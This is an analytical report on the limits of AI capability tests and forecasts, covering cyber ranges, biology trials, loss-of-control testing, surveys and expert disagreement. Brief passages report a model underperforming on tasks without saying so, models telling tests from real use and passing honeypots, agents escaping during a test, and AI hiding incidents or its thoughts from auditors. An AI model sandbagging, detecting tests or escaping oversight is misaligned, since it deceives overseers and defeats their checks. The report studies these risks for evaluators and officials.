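Faster AI research worries officials mainly because it could produce dangerous abilities sooner, and they use capability tests to find out whether it has. They can learn more from a model's success than from its failure. A model that breaks into a practice network can evidently break into networks of that kind, but a model that fails may still have the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

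### Why a failure proves less than a success

On the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. After researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first score was far below what the model could do.

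How much a model's failure on a capability test should reassure an official depends on how often the test catches models that have the ability. Suppose models without the ability always fail, and an official initially puts the chance that a model has it at 50%. If the test catches 95% of capable models, a failure lowers the official's estimate to about 5%. If it catches 40%, perhaps because the testers gave poor instructions, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 38%.

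Repeating the test a dozen times gives limited reassurance. If the model fails all 12 times, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 22%. At a 22% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would get in at least once about 92% of the time.

A model may also refuse a dangerous task or deliberately do badly on it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises testers to check for both. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some tasks without saying so. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

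### When models stop failing

Even a well-run test can rule out an ability only while models fail it. Once they pass, testers need a harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests that Anthropic had used to show earlier models couldn't automate its research. The company then relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, which outsiders may understandably distrust.

According to an argument made in 2026, if AI keeps improving at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier may be able to rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models by mid-2027. Harder tests may not be finished in time. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, and models might pass the tasks before the test was ready.

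Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to KBY Technologies. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The range is still useful for testing weaker models, but it can't measure the limits of the best ones.

An easier way to clear a model is to show that it scores consistently below an older one that developers already consider safe. This works for most new models but not for the strongest, which officials worry about most.

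### From a practice network to a real attack

Whether an ability leads to harm depends on who can use it, what else they need, and how well defenders respond. The Zero Energy result is a good first example because AISI described the result's limits in detail.

The models had to gain administrator control over the research systems of a fictional company. They started without login details, and nobody had planted a way in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

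The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models more internal access than intended. It was harder in other ways, because real networks are full of old, half-forgotten systems that tend to make a break-in easier, and a skilled human attacker could have guided the models or given them a bigger budget.

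AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks. Both statements fit the evidence, since the test measured a lower bound under artificial conditions.

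Danger also depends on who has access to a capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Attackers can try to get around the safeguards or wait for open models to catch up. KBY Technologies reports that open models are about four to six months behind, and that the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level during 2027. Defenders therefore have a little time to prepare.

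The attackers of autumn 2026 didn't need anything so advanced, because they exploited familiar weaknesses. According to Martin, they used software that security professionals had designed for practice attacks. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC judged that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent. A test only for new kinds of attack would have missed this danger, because the harm came from ordinary attacks carried out at scale.

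Defenders had some advantages. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. It also thinks that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But he also relays a warning from David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

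The same article, from 22 September, reported no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches, although the NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to that month. The rise may have begun before officials could see it, so observed harm can also be a late signal.

### Why biology is harder to test

Testers can't watch a model carry out a biological attack from start to finish, so they study parts of one. The Frontier Model Forum describes two main methods. In a bottleneck assessment, experts pick a step that would stop most people, such as practical laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can help a novice through it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without.

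What a capability test shows about danger depends on which step toward harm it measures. In an invented example, a novice has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and then a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work, so the chance of doing both is 0.2%. An AI model that raises the chance of making a workable plan to 80% raises the total to 0.8%. If it also raises the chance of completing the laboratory work to 20%, the total becomes 16%. High scores on written biology questions are mostly evidence about planning, so they can't show by themselves how much the danger has grown.

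Trials with novices come closer to the real question, but small ones are hard to interpret. Suppose four of 20 people succeed with AI and one of 20 succeeds without it. The success rate is four times as high with AI, but if the same five people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the AI group about 17% of the time. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but these studies take months, and by then the company may have released a stronger model.

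Who the attacker is also matters. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably get more out of a model than an amateur could, but perhaps not more than a government with its own experts. Such a government might not need the model's help, at least until AI exceeds what its experts can do. If AI companies lose control of a model, or release it openly, testers no longer have versions that attackers can't get.

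Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. That seems sensible, because biological attacks are rare, so defenders have fewer chances to learn from experience than in cybersecurity, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. But safeguards added for this reason are evidence of the companies' uncertainty and don't show that the models were dangerous.

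### How testing effort affects the delay

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how long testers take to notice that AI has become dangerous. The model ranks all dangers on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the main example. AI moves up one point per time step. Tests can reveal only dangers that AI has already reached, and the testers' estimate is the highest level revealed so far. The estimate therefore tends to be too low and is never too high.

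If testing is equally thorough at every level, the chance that testers have still missed a threshold when AI is *d* points past it is

e^(−*kd*)

where *k* is the detection rate, which rises with testing effort. At a rate of 0.5, testers have a 61% chance of still being unaware one point past the threshold. At a rate of 2, the chance is only 14%.

The table uses a threshold at level 5. Its last column shows what happens if the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because testers have few tests for the most serious dangers.

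| Detection rate | Average delay, if testers notice | Chance of never noticing | Chance of never noticing if testing thins out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 steps | 8% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5 steps | Almost none | 9% |

If a step took four months, the higher rate would shorten the average delay from six months to two. A government that needed four months to prepare a response would value that difference highly.

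The risk of never noticing the danger depends heavily on having tests beyond the threshold. Testers lack these when the best models have solved their hardest range. But Bova and colleagues don't recommend putting all the effort into those tests. Testers who neglect the lower levels can't see the danger approaching and may be unprepared when they detect it, so they need tests both near the current frontier and well above it.

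The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers can't be ranked neatly on one scale. An AI model that helps with cyberattacks may be useless in a laboratory. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a company facing a launch deadline has a motive to dismiss a real warning as a false one. Still, the main lesson is that spending on tests gives more warning time only if some of the tests are hard enough, and this doesn't depend on the exact figures.

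### Why loss of control is harder to test

More testing helps less with a danger that no test can reveal. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and people can't stop it, presents this difficulty.

To assess misuse, testers need to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. They can do this by using a version without safeguards or by training it further. To assess loss of control, they would have to draw out everything the model could do by itself, including abilities nobody has thought to look for. Extra training can make a model show its full ability at tasks people know how to do. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has examples for training a model to reveal an attack method humans haven't discovered.

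The danger also depends on what a system tends to do. Testers sometimes set up honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. Misbehaviour in a honeypot is important evidence, but good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may be trustworthy or may have recognised the test. More realistic honeypots make the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

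For systems that nobody has built yet, testers hope that weaker, related abilities will appear before dangerous ones and give them time to prepare, but both could appear together. Testing a finished model might also be too late, because a system could escape during training or internal use. OpenAI's agents escaped in July during a test, before any deployment.

These are good reasons not to treat a clean result as proof of safety, but weaker reasons to ignore it. Officials approve medicines and aircraft without proof that nothing will go wrong, and if many honest attempts to provoke bad behaviour fail, that should count as some evidence of safety. But regulators can usually withdraw a bad medicine, and they might not be able to withdraw an AI system that had escaped human control.

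### Whether the warnings will come in time

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at AISI and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he argues that the most basic disagreements about AI's dangers probably won't be resolved until it is too late to change course. He wants a pause now, and gives a rough 50% chance that superhuman AI will kill everyone. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks four skills would be enough: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning with other agents. Tests like Zero Energy can measure hacking fairly well. Concealment is much harder to measure, because a test can't distinguish a model that conceals its thoughts perfectly from one that isn't concealing anything.

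Irving explained the reasoning more fully in an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. All the evidence on whether AI companies' safety methods work comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. He expects a "phase shift" when AI surpasses the people supervising it, and nobody knows whether models will still behave well after that. As a small-scale example, he recalls a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

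Companies can learn from most failures by trying again, but a serious enough alignment failure might be irreversible, so Irving doesn't want to wait for one. He also thinks a pause would sacrifice less than people fear, because society has barely begun to use existing models. But he accepts that superhuman AI could be 10 to 20 years away, which would give researchers more time to answer some of the open questions.

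Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect deployment to reveal dangerous behaviour while it is still clumsy and fairly harmless. The autumn cyberattacks partly support this view, since they were easy to detect and defenders already knew how to stop most of them. The attacks are much weaker evidence about loss of control, because people chose the targets and the AI had no need to hide from its own users.

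Evidence favouring one side could emerge before superhuman AI exists. Models already outperform most people in parts of mathematics and programming. Researchers could train a model to behave well on work its supervisors can check, give it work they can't easily check, and later have specialists examine the results at length. If good behaviour carried over in many such trials, Irving's phase shift would look less likely. Frequent failures like Sparrow's would make good behaviour in today's models much less reassuring.

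Incident records could also help if they showed when a behaviour began as well as when somebody noticed it. They would support Narayanan and Kapoor if serious behaviour started mildly and came to light within days, and Irving if audits kept finding serious behaviour months after it began.

Two teams could also search the same logs independently to estimate how many incidents both missed. If each found 20 incidents and 10 were the same, they would have found 30 between them. Each team would have found half of the other's incidents, which suggests that each catches about half of all incidents and that the true total is around 40. But this assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. If an AI system were good at hiding incidents, both teams would miss them and the estimate would be too low.

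## How accurate surveys and forecasts of AI have been

Capability tests cover only existing AI systems, so officials who want to know about future ones have to rely on forecasts, which they usually receive as a single year or percentage. How far to trust that number depends on how the forecasters arrived at it and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

### How a survey arrives at a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It was then the largest survey of its kind. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date, which people often call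 the median, is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

To turn researchers' survey answers into a single forecast of when AI will reach a milestone, analysts fit a probability distribution to each researcher's answers and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. In the second step, for example, the result depends on the type of average used. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%.

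The wording of the question can matter even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2047, but when they asked about every occupation, it was 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them that way. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The survey team doesn't know why. Only the people who got the second question had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon, and thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Having a hard case in mind may have led them to give later dates.

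Forecasts also depend on the form in which respondents answer. A randomly chosen half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. On the question about every task, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years. If the survey had used only one version, its headline date could have been 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

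Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same mix of questions, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 in the estimated date by which AI could do every task probably reflects a real change of opinion. Even the version of the question that produced later dates in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined answer from 2022.

### Panels and markets

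In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first results from this panel, known as LEAP. The panel has more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

Some of LEAP's questions concern things nobody officially records, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". For these, the institute asks panelists to predict how the panel itself will vote. In November 2025, the institute mistakenly announced that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of events. A panelist who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and most would choose "slow" would have answered 23%, while giving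 "rapid" almost no chance of winning the vote. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP participants forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

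It is easy to overlook that these forecasts assume AGI will arrive this century. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%. Experts gave a 75% chance of arrival before 2065 on the same condition, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The definition of AGI is also easy to misquote. A footnote to the institute's own announcement describes AGI as beating top human performance, which is harder than the actual definition of beating the 90th percentile.

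Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, which is a different measure from when they expect AGI. The institute used a ten-point scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. The next two waves, in May to July, covered AI's risks and benefits.

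Prediction markets produce forecasts through trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 30 cents, traders are in effect giving the event about a 30% chance. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets put AGI in the 2030s, well before the panel's dates. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Markets are also less dependable on distant questions, because few traders want to lock up money for decades to correct a price.

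### Keeping score

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions usually get a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome). A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. For example, if a type of event happens 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.16, while one who says 100% will average 0.20.

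For quantities such as revenue, it is simpler to compare the median forecast with the outcome. If forecasters have no general bias, about half of the outcomes should be above the median forecast and half below.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which failed to get experts and superforecasters to agree about extinction risk, also included short-range questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on these, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

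AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people, mostly its own readers, to forecast how AI would advance during 2025. Half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
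|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

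The forecasts for maths and research were very close. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey's starting figure was a few months old. Even if the forecasters had known the up-to-date figure and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge their accuracy, and because OpenAI sets these ratings itself, they had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. Still,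 they underestimated the danger that many officials worry about most, because they didn't expect AI to give novices meaningful help with weapons so soon.

### A forecast that nearly came true during the survey

In LEAP's spring wave, experts and superforecasters predicted the best model's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR announced that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

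The experts' forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the long-run rate METR reported in 2025. If the horizon doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast was reasonable if the older trend still held, but by then there was good evidence of a faster one. The experts also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. By Naam's rough conversion from benchmark scores, the best models had passed eight hours by September 2026.

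The panel was even further off on mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 experts answered that August and September, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

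The experts' Brier score on this question is a respectable 0.16, because they thought the event more likely than not. But the score ignores timing. A 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out to only about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and most experts presumably thought AI had a better chance in later years than in the first. One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but another survey was even further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind.

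### Which way the errors run

Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everybody had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. The conclusion is convenient for Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had underestimated progress too.

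Most forecasting errors on benchmarks have underestimated progress. Todd, a LEAP panelist, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's mostly junior forecasters did better on FrontierMath than most of LEAP's eminent ones, who answered months later with more evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the forecasts from AI Digest and in *AI 2027* were too high.

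Forecasters have also underestimated AI adoption and revenue. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. The AI Futures Project underestimated revenue even though, by its own count, AI had progressed more slowly overall than in its scenario.

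The pattern does not hold for AI's effects on society. AI Digest's forecasters expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably take this as support for their view that progress in AI itself is a poor guide to how fast society will change, although the revenue figures are harder to reconcile with it.

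Forecasts of how people will react to AI can also be hard to score. In the LEAP wave on risks, experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it would have surprised anyone who took the forecast to mean that governments probably wouldn't restrict such models for years.

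AI forecasts can be too fast as well as too slow. For 15 of the 18 tasks on which Grace and colleagues could compare answers from 2016 and 2023, the expected date had moved later, which suggests that researchers in 2016 had been too optimistic about many tasks. The recent underestimates aren't independent of each other. If better training methods make every model improve faster than expected, forecasts of maths scores, coding scores and revenue will all be too low for the same reason, so ten such errors may be little better evidence of a lasting bias than one or two.

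Forecasters can also correct their own errors. Todd attributes many of his early errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025. An official who simply moved every forecast date forward by a few years might therefore be correcting a mistake the forecaster no longer makes. The official would do better to ask which trend a forecast assumes and whether recent results still fit it.

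### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the forecasting accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. In February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

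Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024 and that AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the point is sound. The institute gave the same caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

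There is also some doubt about what the benchmark rewards. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August no AI system or human group with enough results to test had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions by mostly copying the price.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on old human forecasts by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat the best AI systems by about 20 points a question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The top four individual forecasters were still human. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held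 five of the top ten places in the platform's open summer competition. De Neufville, who now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered two predictions as tests of their view. These results bear on one of them, that AI would not forecast political events meaningfully better than trained people. The prediction has held so far, since AI has roughly caught up on forecasting in general but hasn't clearly pulled ahead. One or two more years of similar progress would probably refute it.

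Cheap AI forecasts could still be useful to officials. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional forecasts, which RAND's researchers want for policy. These are hard to check, because a government that adopts a policy never finds out what would have happened without it.

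### From next year's scores to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were equally accurate on the short-range questions but very far apart on extinction, so their short-range record doesn't show which group to believe about long-range danger. AI Digest's survey gave a similar result for timelines. People who expected machines to be better at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected this later.

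Epoch AI suggests that two people can predict the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much benchmark progress shows about how far away AGI is. Even if both forecast next year's scores perfectly, the results would not settle their disagreement.

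LEAP's wave on risks gives a rough idea of how much short-range evidence should change an estimate of danger. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It answered separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

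| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts' overall estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, both figures would fit a chance of about one in four that progress is rapid. (The panel also had a moderate scenario, and medians don't combine this neatly, so this is only a rough guide.)

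Suppose the surprises of 2026 persuaded an expert to raise the chance of rapid progress from one in four to three in four. Even that large a change would only double the expert's estimate of danger for 2050, from 2% to 4%. The larger uncertainty is in the 5% estimate for a world of rapid progress, which benchmark scores cannot check. Someone who puts that figure at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.05% can both accept every result so far.

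The Forecasting Research Institute publishes a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe. Readers can use it to see quickly how those estimates change after an event. But the models, like superforecasters, have shown skill on short-range questions, which gives little reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe more than anyone else's.

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, LEAP's median expert predicts $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, with even odds that it happens by 2035 if it happens at all. Over the next decade, checking such forecasts could show whether experts who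 have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would advance also underestimate how soon it will cause harm. But the catastrophe in the table would kill over ten million times as many people as an event that kills 50, so judging forecasts of it from even an excellent record on smaller harms would require a long extrapolation.

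## Attempts to narrow the disagreement between experts

Experts who forecast the next year of AI progress about equally well can still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, so several groups have brought them together to find out why. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds, even though they had incentives to share persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

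Some readers blamed the tournament's format. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and had too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tested this idea with a smaller, more intensive study.

### Eight weeks of argument

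*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023. The team recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

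Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. They then argued on an online forum. They also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

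| Group | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

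The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, and the researchers found moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. The concerned group knew, for instance, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and would require many things to go wrong. However, being able to summarise an argument doesn't quite show that someone appreciates its strength. The study also tested this explanation more thoroughly for the sceptics, who spent more than twice as long on the study as the concerned group and had extra reading and sessions with experts on AI risk.

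### Looking for a crux before 2030

Another possibility was that the groups expected different things in the next few years and would agree once they saw what happened. Participants and researchers therefore came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger dispute. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the most promising questions, and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

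The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 wouldn't settle this by itself, because the question requires all three abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for one typical pair of participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

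| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a figure of about 22%. Weighted by that figure, the average gap between the two is 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%. Most of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less concerned if testers did not find the abilities, while a positive result would widen the gap.

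Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the danger at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. Sceptics this confident must therefore expect nearly all evidence to leave their estimates about the same.

Several popular topics were no use as cruxes. The median participant on either side wouldn't have changed their estimate at all if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the US required testing of AI systems before deployment. The same was true if AI wrote five hit iPhone apps and five review articles in good academic journals, a much higher bar than the one app in the first CRUX trial.

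The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* reports that an Anthropic employee has since used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the median sceptic's estimate of the danger was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, so even a result this impressive should have almost no effect on that group. The median concerned participant would be slightly less worried.

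The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while sceptics wouldn't move. Sceptics would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. This can be reasonable, since a change of mind among people you trust suggests that they have seen something new. An official who wants a test result to persuade both groups should therefore probably involve people whom each group trusts.

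### Disagreement about speed, and about arguments

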